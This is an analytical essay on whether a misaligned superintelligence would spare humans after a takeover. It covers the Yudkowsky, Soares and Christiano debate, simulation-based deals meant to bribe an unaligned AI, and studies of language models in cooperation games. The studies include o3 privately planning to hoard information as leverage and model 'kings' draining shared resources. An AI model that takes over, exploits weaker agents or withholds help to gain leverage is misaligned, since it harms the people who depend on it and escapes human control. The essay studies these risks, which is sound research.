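A superintelligence that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. Only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light fall on Earth, so the AI would lose that share of the energy if it left a gap for the planet. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77, which is about the same share of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it, even though he would never miss the money.

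Yudkowsky was answering people who want to speed up AI development and who say that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big. The comparison with Arnault works against that argument. If an AI has no wish to keep Earth lit, leaving a gap for sunlight is a small loss that brings it nothing. Random generosity wouldn't help much either. Arnault could spend $77 about 2.2 billion times before he ran out of money, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

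But rich people do give money away. After the fire at Notre-Dame in 2019, Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild the cathedral, nearly three million times as much as $77. They presumably cared about the building, or about how the gift would look. Yudkowsky accepts that such gifts happen. He writes that whether Arnault would part with $77 depends almost entirely on whether he wanted to, and very little on the size of his fortune. He adds that an AI that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or around five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The small amount of energy needed therefore matters only if the AI already has some concern for humans.

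Even without concern for people, an AI with modest wants might spare them, because it would take a few gigawatts and stop. Yudkowsky replies that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. That is a good reason to expect ambitious AIs, but an ambitious AI could still have some concern for people.

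The delay caused by sparing humans may matter more to an AI than the lost sunlight. An AI in a hurry might build its first factories on Earth, and keeping the planet fit for humans would slow it down. As time passes, the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. David Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay loses about one five-billionth of the reachable universe. If sparing humans took an extra month, which is a guess, the loss would be about one part in 60 billion. Matolcsi allows that the loss could be much larger if alien civilisations were expanding towards us and claiming territory.

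People could also be a danger to the AI because they might build another superintelligence. An AI that can enclose the sun could surely monitor eight billion people, but it would be weaker in its first weeks, when killing them might seem simpler than monitoring them.

### Christiano and Soares on slight kindness

In 2023 Soares and Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, argued online about whether an AI would have even this much concern. Christiano measured an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping whatever weak agents exist get what they want. He thought humanity's share was above one millionth, while a trillionth might be enough to save humans from a superintelligence. By these estimates, someone who is 90 percent sure that an AI will kill everyone out of indifference must be confident that it will be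 at least a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed.

Christiano thought that kindness on this scale uses so little of an agent's resources that evolution and training put little pressure on the agent to lose it. Whether a mind has any would then depend on accidents of its development, and a mind with many loosely connected preferences would be more likely to have a kind one. He added that developers train AIs to imitate people, who are often kind, and reward them for seeming kind. By contrast, no one guided human evolution to make people kind to cows.

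A sceptic could say that humans ask about kindness only because they happen to have it, so the question was chosen to fit the evidence. Christiano answered that any species about to build a superintelligence would want to know whether it would be kind, whether or not the species itself was. This meets the objection, but humans are still a single example, and Christiano did not claim that one example settles much. He thought it could leave the chance of a slightly kind AI at around 50 percent or somewhat lower, but not near zero.

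Soares doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. The fish would then not get what they want, even though he liked them and the price was trivial, because he would spend the money on a similar project that he liked better. This is an objection to the third premise, since a tiny budget for the weak does not protect them if something slightly different competes for the same money.

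He granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way, living humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thought there were too many ways to get this wrong. An AI that simply granted wishes would let careless people destroy themselves, and it is unclear what it would do for a baby, whose preferences don't include growing up.

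Christiano thought this made helping sound harder than it is. People who want to help a weaker creature and can talk to it will ask what it wants. If it regards their plan as no better than murder, they will try something else. Soares replied that a creature might agree to every step and still end up with an outcome it would have rejected at the start. That can happen, but it is very different from killing everyone.

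During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards thinking that an unaligned AI would keep existing humans around and reshape them to suit itself instead of killing them. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent, because an AI with a little kindness might fight humans for control or have other preferences that outweighed its kindness. He also accepted that an AI would eventually lose its kindness if developers kept training it, long after it became clever, in situations where kindness was a serious handicap.

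The human record with animals supports Christiano's first premise, since people spend more than a millionth of what they have on creatures that can do nothing for them. The record is much less encouraging on the third premise. Christiano says humans kill cows only when it meaningfully helps them get something else, but with farmed animals the gain can be as small as a slightly cheaper dinner. If an AI wanted anything from humans, or from the places where they live, as much as people want cheap chicken, a trillionth part of kindness would not stop it.

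### Caring about something like humans

People admired some qualities in wolves, such as loyalty to the pack, and bred dogs that had more of them. They then exterminated wolves across most of western Europe while keeping dogs as pets. Their affection was real, but it was for an improved version of the wolf, and for centuries it did not help wolves themselves.

An AI's concern for humans could go the same way. It might learn to value conversation with grateful, clearly spoken people, then find that it could manufacture better conversation partners. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". Even then, the AI might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly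 all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might store everyone's brain as software in a simulated world, where the first person to master the controls could become dictator until the stars burned out.

They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and compare them with human conservation. Even people who love nature might get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, or give anaesthetic to animals that larvae are eating alive. People's wish to preserve something mixes with their other desires, so they preserve an altered version of it. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them too.

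Their examples are good evidence that "a little concern" is too vague to rely on, but weaker evidence about how often slight concern would go wrong, because anyone can list many bad outcomes for almost any motive. Christiano's point about asking also rules out several of them. Most people would object to the software dictatorship if the AI consulted them beforehand, and an AI that cared about their answer would drop the plan. Asking wouldn't rule out the nematode paradise, because an AI that built it would be giving each human only one vote among quintillions.

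### Extinction and survival without power

Whalers reduced the western South Atlantic's humpback population by more than 98 percent, but it survived. The same proportional loss would leave about 130 million people alive out of eight billion, which would be the worst disaster in history, though not extinction. People could also all survive but have no say in what happens to them, which is roughly the position of well-guarded gorillas.

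The comparison with animals suggests fairly clearly that humans would survive only where much more powerful agents tolerated them. Almost every large wild mammal now lives only where people tolerate it. The animals that do well against human wishes are mostly ones like rats, which are small, hide easily and breed fast. Humans have none of those advantages.

The record on extinction is mixed. Early humans probably wiped out most of the largest plant-eating mammals, yet the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists fewer than 2 percent of all mammal species as having died out since 1500. Humans resemble those extinct giant mammals in being large and slow to breed, and they occupy a lot of land that an AI might want. But early hunters may not have noticed that they were causing extinctions, whereas a superintelligence would know exactly how many people were left. If it had even a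 slight wish to keep some, it wouldn't lose the last ones by accident. The comparison therefore suggests that a species living beside a much stronger one will most likely lose power, and that extinction is a serious possibility if it gets in the way.

Forecasts about AI are similarly divided. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that large fractions of humanity would die if misaligned AIs took over, but describes literal extinction as unlikely. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider it overwhelmingly more likely that everyone would die. They compare their warning to telling a friend who is about to drink poison that it will kill them. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend's life and leave them paralysed, but that possibility would not change the advice.

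That seems right for deciding whether to risk a takeover, and Redwood Research agrees that lowering the expected death toll from 90 percent to 25 percent shouldn't change people's actions much. The difference matters more for the argument about cooperation. An AI that let sunlight keep reaching Earth and otherwise ignored people would leave them no poorer than they are today, and far better off than any gorilla. But they would live only because the AI allowed it, and neither side would be working with the other. So even if an AI would spare humans because doing so takes few of its resources, that is less than Hall and other optimists hope for.

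### Someone stronger than the AI

An AI with no concern for humans at all might still spare them in order to please, or avoid angering, somebody else.

1. However powerful an agent is, it can't be sure that nobody is more powerful.
2. A more powerful party might reward it for treating the weak well, or punish it for treating them badly.
3. Treating the weak well is cheap.
4. So a prudent agent will treat them well even if it doesn't care about them.

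The stronger party could be an alien civilisation that the AI meets later, or whoever runs the simulation the AI may unknowingly be living in. Some writers also include distant traders with whom the AI could never communicate. In what is called acausal trade, each side would work out what the other was likely to do and act on that.

Soares, in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), written with some help from Yudkowsky, objects to all three. An AI that wants paperclips will spare humans only if it expects to end up with more paperclips, so "someone still needs to pay it". Kind aliens might be willing to pay for humans, but the AI could scan everyone's brain, kill them, and keep the scans in case a buyer turned up. Distant traders who liked flourishing civilisations would get better value by supporting them in places where a friendly AI was already in charge.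 Nobody knows what simulators want. They might reward an AI for kindness, but they might equally reward it for pursuing its own goals skilfully or for making corkscrews.

Matolcsi tries to meet these objections with a specific offer. Suppose that humans somewhere build a superintelligence that shares their goals, and spread across many galaxies. They use a small part of their wealth to simulate many societies on the verge of building AI, in enough detail that a newly powerful AI couldn't tell them from reality. Some of the simulated AIs take over their worlds. If one of them leaves its humans free, and alters its own code so that it always will, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms the humans, or first tries to find out whether it is being tested, it can expect at most a computer to run on.

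Now an AI takes over the real Earth. For all it knows, it is one of the simulated ones. Sparing humans costs it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is simulated. If *q* is the chance that it is in such a simulation, and it cares only about the number of planets it gets, it should spare humans when

10*q* > 1 − *q*,

that is, when *q* is more than one in eleven, or about 9 percent. Matolcsi expects *q* to be well above that, because the simulators can run as many simulations as they need.

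Suppose that civilisations like ours succeed with probability *a*. For every one that succeeds, (1 − *a*)/*a* fail, and each failure leaves an AI that has to give up one planet. The successful civilisation must compensate these AIs, so it has to give up more than (1 − *a*)/*a* planets in total. If *a* is one in a thousand, that is about a thousand planets, a negligible share of what a civilisation with many galaxies would own. In comments on his own post, Soares suggested that humanity might be as far from success as 75 lucky coin tosses in a row. A successful civilisation would then have to give up about 4 × 10²² planets, and Soares thought that successful civilisations couldn't secure even one star for the failed ones if they gave up everything they had.

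Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are nearly that bad. He also argues that the relevant chance is that of civilisations broadly similar to ours, not of ours from its exact present position. His case is the stronger one, because nobody understands the problem well enough to justify odds of one in 10²², and at any less extreme odds the resources offered in exchange would be small enough to give up.

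He also answers some of Soares's other objections. Soares had argued that an AI could recognise a simulation run on present-day technology, and that a well-designed AI would refuse to give in to threats. Matolcsi replies that his simulators would have galaxies' worth of computers, and that an AI that turned down his offer would face nothing worse than being quietly retired. He grants that an AI might imagine too many kinds of simulator to act on any one of them, but he thinks a simulation of Earth at this particular moment would most probably be run by descendants of Earth.

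The winners might not keep their promise, since their own families would already be safe and the ten planets could hold a lot of happy people. One reader of Matolcsi's post compared his promise to a child's vow to spend all the money he earns as an adult on comic books. Matolcsi replied that he would probably keep his word. The deal could still work if the AI saw only an even chance of receiving the planets, though *q* would then have to exceed one in six instead of one in eleven. It would fail if the AI dismissed the whole idea as fantasy, which Matolcsi admits could happen. He also accepts that an AI in a rush to seize power could kill a great many people first. He concludes only that nobody should put the chance of AI killing literally everyone above 80 percent.

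*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* proposes a stranger test for an agent that is certain it has no superior. Simulators would place the agent in a world where even the rules of logic seemed to guarantee its supremacy. If it spared some of that world's resources for weaker creatures, they would give it real resources. The post also advises humans to treat weaker animals kindly, because humans can't be sure that nobody is testing them.

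People have believed versions of this idea for thousands of years, so there is some evidence of how it affects the strong. Billions of people believe that a god watches and judges them, and most of them eat meat, because they don't think their god minds. Jains believe that harming animals brings bad karma, and in Pew's 2021 survey of India, 92 percent of them called themselves vegetarian, compared with 10 percent of Indian Christians. Upbringing and community must account for part of that gap, but it still suggests that the strong can be led to spare the weak if they expect to suffer for harming them. An AI would have to guess whether its own judges, if it had any, cared about humans.

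## What tests of AI systems show

Nobody can yet test how a superintelligence would treat humans, but researchers can have existing language models play the games that the Warwick students played. They can also compare ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models can usually solve harder problems, so the comparison is a rough test of whether greater intelligence brings more cooperation.

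### Reasoning and free-riding

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models in several games. One was a public goods game, in which each of four players has 100 points and can keep them or put them in a common pot. The experimenters double the pot and split it equally among the players. If everyone contributes, everyone ends up with 200 points. But each player gets back only 50 of the 100 points they put in, so they would earn 50 more by keeping them, whatever the others do.

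The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 single-round trials.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96 | 93 |

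The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the drop varied greatly. Claude's cooperation hardly changed, so long reasoning doesn't have to make a model selfish. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without long reasoning.

Li and Shirado also varied how much a single model reasoned, because the models in a pair may differ in more than their reasoning. GPT-4o contributed to the pot in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 percent when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half. Li and Shirado see a parallel with an experiment in which Rand and colleagues found that people who decided faster were more likely to cooperate. Researchers still debate how to interpret the result of that experiment.

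A player who cares only about their own score in a single round should keep the points, so the reasoning models may just have been better at working that out. Intelligence has more chance to help players cooperate in a repeated game. Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds, telling them after each one what the others had done. Groups of GPT-4o kept cooperating at a very high rate, while groups of o1 cooperated only about 20 percent of the time throughout. The higher-scoring Warwick students had learned over a session that cooperating earned them more, but o1 did not. However, the students knew how likely another round was, and Li and Shirado didn't tell the models in advance that the game would repeat.

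In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 somewhat more. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5 percent and settled below 50 percent. Groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put in a pot. The experimenters increased the pot by 60 percent and then split it. Each round, every copy could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. A member who spent one token on punishment took three from the target.

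The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none of them free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Two reasoning models contributed much less. The average was 5.4 tokens for o1-mini, which free-rode 69 percent of the time, and 9.2 for o1-preview, which free-rode 51 percent of the time. People in the experiment that inspired the study averaged 18.3.

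Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran a third reasoning model, o3-mini, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. It contributed more as effort increased, averaging 9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 tokens. But its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round at low effort to 37.0 at high effort, less than the 40 that agents earn if nobody contributes. Punishment presumably caused the shortfall, because contributions can only increase a group's total and rewards only move tokens between agents.

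### When helping costs nothing

When a model defects in a social dilemma, it is hard to tell whether it is selfish or has just correctly worked out that defecting earns more. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests models in a setting where withholding help brings no advantage. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds in an office-like setting. Each copy always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces of information. Other copies hold most of the pieces, and a public directory lists who has what. An agent loses nothing by asking for a piece or by sending one, since the sender keeps a copy. Every agent has instructions to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system. A simple program that always asks, sends and submits completes about 204 tasks.

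None of the eight models reached that number. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, with 79 percent of it. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50 percent. Across all eight, performance had almost no correlation with capability, as measured by Chatbot Arena rankings. A test with eight models could easily miss a moderate relationship, though, and the result doesn't show that more capable models generally cooperate less.

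Yadav and colleagues then tested whether the weaker performers were unable or unwilling to cooperate by automating one half of the job at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece and the model only had to decide whether to send what others asked for, so a low score suggests unwillingness. In the other, software answered every request truthfully and the model only had to ask for pieces and submit finished tasks, so a low score suggests inability. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of the simple program's.

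| Model | Ordinary version | Software asks, model shares | Software shares, model asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

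Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to share but bad at asking. GPT-4.1-mini did poorly at both. Yadav and colleagues classify o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini as able but unwilling, because they did very well when software shared for them and badly when they had to do the sharing.

In o3's case, its private reasoning supports this. About 39 percent of its recorded thoughts contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. o3 described one piece as "a great bargaining chip", although it would have lost nothing by sending it.

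The label fits o3-mini less well. In the ordinary version, it answered about 95 percent of requests and completed half the tasks, which it could hardly have done by hoarding. Its output fell by two-thirds when software made the requests instead, so something about that version, perhaps the flood of requests, may have changed how it behaved.

Small changes raised some models' output a lot. When Yadav and colleagues paid agents $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of what a task earned, o3's output nearly tripled, to about 49 percent of the simple program's. In another version, the researchers told agents to ask for everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as they could. This roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83 percent. Hiding what other agents had earned more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output but cut Claude Sonnet 4's by 15 percent.

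Plain instructions helped o3 a surprising amount, given that an agent determined to hoard would have ignored them. Perhaps o3 had not fully understood that cooperating meant sending things when asked. Either way, the remedy was simple, but o3 had cooperated less without it despite its greater intelligence.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

By 2026, ordinary models were defecting too. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In single rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with or without reasoning) nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models.

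However, they had told every model to maximise its own points. A model that follows this instruction and understands the game should defect, so the result is evidence of obedience and competence as much as of selfishness. Tewolde and colleagues ran a more useful test by changing the games in several ways to see what the same models do when cooperation can serve their own interests. In the table, 0 percent means the models earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100 percent means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated.

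| Change to the game | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 7% |
| Reputation, longer record | Players meet new partners and see their past moves, and those of the people they played | 23% |
| Reputation, shorter record | Players meet new partners and see only their past moves | 32% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again with a probability of 80 percent | 59% |
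| Mediator | Players can let a third party move for them, following a published plan | 70% |
| Contract | Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 80% |

Contracts work by changing what players earn when they defect. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the partner gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract under which a lone defector gives the partner 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2. Under this contract, a player earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

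A mediator can achieve much the same by promising to cooperate for both players if both hand over their move, and to defect for a player who hands it over alone. Nobody can take advantage of a player who trusts the mediator. The models had to propose the contracts and mediators themselves and vote on them, and one well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, mediators, contracts and reputation with the longer record can all sustain full cooperation among rational players. The gaps between the results therefore reflect how well the models used these mechanisms. The models were worst at using reputation. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, so a good reputation did little to help a player.

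The researchers also simulated a society in which people switch to whichever models earn most. In the original game, what little cooperation there was nearly disappeared. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the models came to earn at least 99 percent of what they would under full cooperation. They mostly justified their choices by their own interests. This is some of the best evidence for Hall's premise that capable agents will deal honestly when it is in their interest. But their cooperation depended heavily on the rules, because the same models defected almost every time without these changes.

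Somewhat newer models also adjusted to their partners. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) covers Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. The models' average cooperation score was 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones, who try to take more than their share. Reputation mattered less, with scores of 61.9 for partners with a good reputation and 41.5 for those with a bad one. Adjusting to partners in this way resembles tit for tat, and it protects people only if they can respond when an AI treats them badly.

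### Models that cooperate more than people do

Other studies from 2026 found language models more cooperative than people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1 percent of rounds when they kept the same partner and 28.5 percent when partners changed. A Qwen model cooperated in every round of both versions, and Gemma and Falcon models cooperated in more than 87 percent. A model called Phi cooperated more when partners changed (50 percent of rounds) than when it kept the same partner (28 percent).

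*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a similar result for public goods games. People typically contribute less as these games go on. Of the eleven models with complete results, seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and one contributed less. In the prisoner's dilemma, each model either cooperated far more than people usually do or never cooperated.

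Optimists can fairly cite these results against anyone who thinks language models are selfish by nature, but the results are weak evidence about intelligence. Trusting every stranger as much as an old partner doesn't show good judgment, and a person who noticed the difference would cooperate less with strangers. The models also used punishment badly. Punishment often helps human groups cooperate, but contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on it.

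More information can also make a model less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. GPT-OSS-20B, answering without reasoning, cooperated 99 percent of the time when it saw one round of the prisoner's dilemma and 25 percent when it saw 80. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time, however much history they saw. Longer memory did not increase cooperation in any of the three models, though it should make it easier to reward good partners and punish bad ones.

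### Stronger models and weaker ones

The animal argument is about how the strong treat the weak, but most of these games give every player the same moves. Groups of different models still provide some evidence, because the players differ in ability. In the single-round games of *CoopEval*, GPT-4o earned less than it would have if everyone had defected, because it often cooperated with newer models that did not. Contracts and repetition raised its earnings substantially, to roughly half of what full cooperation would bring, though most of the stronger models earned more. So rules like these can protect a less capable player, at least when the stronger ones have to follow them.

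Bargaining lets a stronger party press its advantage more directly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes models haggling in a supply chain where the two sides have different information. More capable models created more value for the two sides to share. The split varied markedly depending on which company had made the models, and this could matter more than differences in capability. These results fit the view that intelligence increases the total value, while training has a large influence on how it is divided.

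*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied the bargaining position instead of the model. It gave some buyers and sellers good alternatives and plenty of time, and others poor alternatives and little time. The models conceded more in the strong position than in the weak one, and sellers in the weak position still opened with extremely high prices. This behavior looks more like a failure to understand leverage than generosity, so it would be unwise to expect more skilled negotiators to concede as much from a strong position.

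Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one model power over others. Four agents share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. What they leave each round doubles, up to the original $120, but if they leave less than $12, the pool is gone for good. In the equal version, each agent can take up to $30 a round. In another version, a boss moves last, after seeing what the others took. In another, a king also moves last and can take everything that remains. In the harshest version, the king can also lie to the others about how much the pool contains.

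The equal agents usually kept the pool from running out. Across eleven models, the share of runs in which it lasted all 12 rounds fell by 34.5 percent with a boss, 72.7 percent with a king, and 87.3 percent with a king who could lie.

A king who takes too much also lowers his own score. Each player earns points equal to a third of what they take plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. Suppose the three subjects take $15 each, leaving $75. If the king also takes $15, he earns 5 points from that and 15 from the $60 left over. The pool then refills, so he can earn 20 points every round, or 240 in all. If he takes the whole $75, he earns 25 points once and the game ends.

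In this situation, Thompson expects a patient, selfish ruler to tax his subjects instead of robbing them. When Borah asked six models to choose between grabbing as much as possible now and a sustainable policy that paid more over time, each chose the sustainable policy at least 92 percent of the time. But when GPT-4o-mini played the king, it took 96 percent of whatever its subjects had left, and the pool collapsed in the first round.

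The models that did best as king behaved as Thompson's theory predicts. GPT-4o kept the pool going in all five of its runs as king, and o3 did so in two of five. In the successful runs that Borah describes in detail, both models took little until the last round and then took a large share, when there was no future income left to protect. Gemini 3.1 Flash also kept the pool going in every run, and took only about 15 percent of what its subjects left. Newer models were not reliably better kings. GPT-5 lost the pool in all five of its runs as king, although it had kept the pool going in every run as a boss.

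Each version of the game was run only five times. The same model played every role, so the game tests the effect of unequal power among equally intelligent players. Human kings also did damage in the laboratory experiment that Borah copied, so the fault isn't unique to machines.

Status can affect how agents behave even when it gives them no extra options. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that high-status agents were more persuasive and low-status agents complied more often with harmful requests. Model size could reduce these effects.

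### A test of care and control

In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, the computer scientists Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) proposed a test that comes closer to how humans treat animals. They call it the Shepherd Test because a shepherd protects a flock and sometimes kills members of it. The test is meant to assess whether an AI can look after less capable agents, control them, use them for its own ends, and morally justify what it does.

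In one example, a household robot works alongside a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that keeps breaking down, and a simulated pet that sometimes tries to recharge. Nobody tells the household robot how to treat the others, and it earns rewards only for how well the household runs. It might free the cleaning robot when it gets stuck, or keep the pet away from the charger to save electricity.

The paper scores an AI from 0 to 1 on how much it uses weaker agents, controls them, cares for them without benefiting, and puts its own survival first. To pass, an AI must score well above 0.5 on use, control and self-preservation, but it needs only a moderate score for care. An AI that looked after weaker agents and never exploited them would therefore fail. The paper also says that an AI that passed would see the danger of domesticating humans and avoid doing so. That is hard to reconcile with the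 scoring. The test is better at detecting an AI that treats others as humans treat animals than at identifying one people could trust.

Bouneffouf and colleagues propose the test only as a concept and leave building the simulations to future research. Borah's game comes close to part of this test, since its kings control weaker agents and can use them. But it doesn't measure whether a king cares for its subjects when it gains nothing by doing so.

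### What models say and do about animals

In *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022), Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues, including Peter Singer, introduced the term "speciesist bias" for unfair discrimination by AI systems against some animals. They argued that systems learn this bias from human data, in which people treat dogs as family members and pigs as food.

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested whether 17 models could recognise speciesist statements and whether they judged them morally wrong. The models recognised the statements 86 percent of the time on average, but even the model that most often judged them wrong did so only 53 percent of the time. The models judged using animals wrong least often when it was for meat (28 percent) and most often when it was for fur (49 percent), much as one would expect if they had learned from people who eat meat but disapprove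 of fur.

Reasoning had no consistent effect. OpenAI's reasoning model, o3-mini, condemned speciesist statements 23 percent of the time, the second-lowest rate. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, was worse than the company's non-reasoning model, V3, at recognising such statements but showed more moral consideration for animals.

A model's actions can differ from its statements. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for imaginary customers who never mentioned animal welfare. In one scenario, a customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options include a bullfight and a flamenco show. Across the 13 scenarios, random booking would avoid animal exploitation 65 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7 percent of the time, and the other nine models did worse, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2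 at 19 percent.

The comparison with random booking is harsh because the researchers made the harmful option the closest match to each request. A human travel agent might well book the bullfight too, and the study has no human results to compare. Still, the models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 percent of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1 percent of the time. They tended to avoid activities when a larger share of public discussion about them concerned animal welfare. The models seem to have learned people's uneven concern for animals instead of developing a more consistent one.

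In a second version, the models worked for a travel company that said it cared about people, animals and places. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided exploitation 94 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 improved by at least 69 percentage points. The older GPT-4.1 improved by 17 points, to 54 percent. It had avoided exploitation more often than GPT-5.5 when nobody mentioned welfare, but did so less often when the company did. GPT-5.5 seems to have followed its employer's priorities more closely. By this measure, only Claude Opus 4.8 showed much concern for animals without prompting, which is what an optimist would hope for from an intelligent agent.

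### How far the games can be trusted

A model's rate of cooperation can change for reasons unrelated to the choice it faces. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas and multiplied all the penalties by a common factor ranging from 0.01 to 1,000. This doesn't change how the options compare, so a player who cares only about the penalties should act as before. But the models changed their behaviour substantially, often in opposite directions, and the effect depended on whether the prompt was in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic.

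Han and colleagues also told some agents that they were cooperative and others that they were selfish. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. When the penalties were larger, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative. A person who behaved this way would seem to have misread the rules. Most of the five were small, cheap models, and stronger ones may be more consistent, but a single cooperation rate is poor evidence of a model's character.

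Training also makes it hard to isolate the effect of intelligence. Li and Shirado suggest that developers reward models for agreeable answers, which would explain why GPT-4o gave so freely. They trace the selfishness of reasoning models partly to methods first developed to beat experts at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The poker explanation is speculative, but the contrast between o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both reason at length, suggests that how a company trains a model can matter more than whether it reasons.

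The games differ most from the animal argument in their players. Most pit a model against copies of itself or other players with the same moves, and even Borah's subjects were as intelligent as their king and could ruin the pool by taking too much. The voles in the meadow could not harm the town in any comparable way. A closer test would give a highly capable model lasting control over much less capable agents that it didn't need and that could not retaliate, and would put the model at a slight disadvantage if it left them alone.
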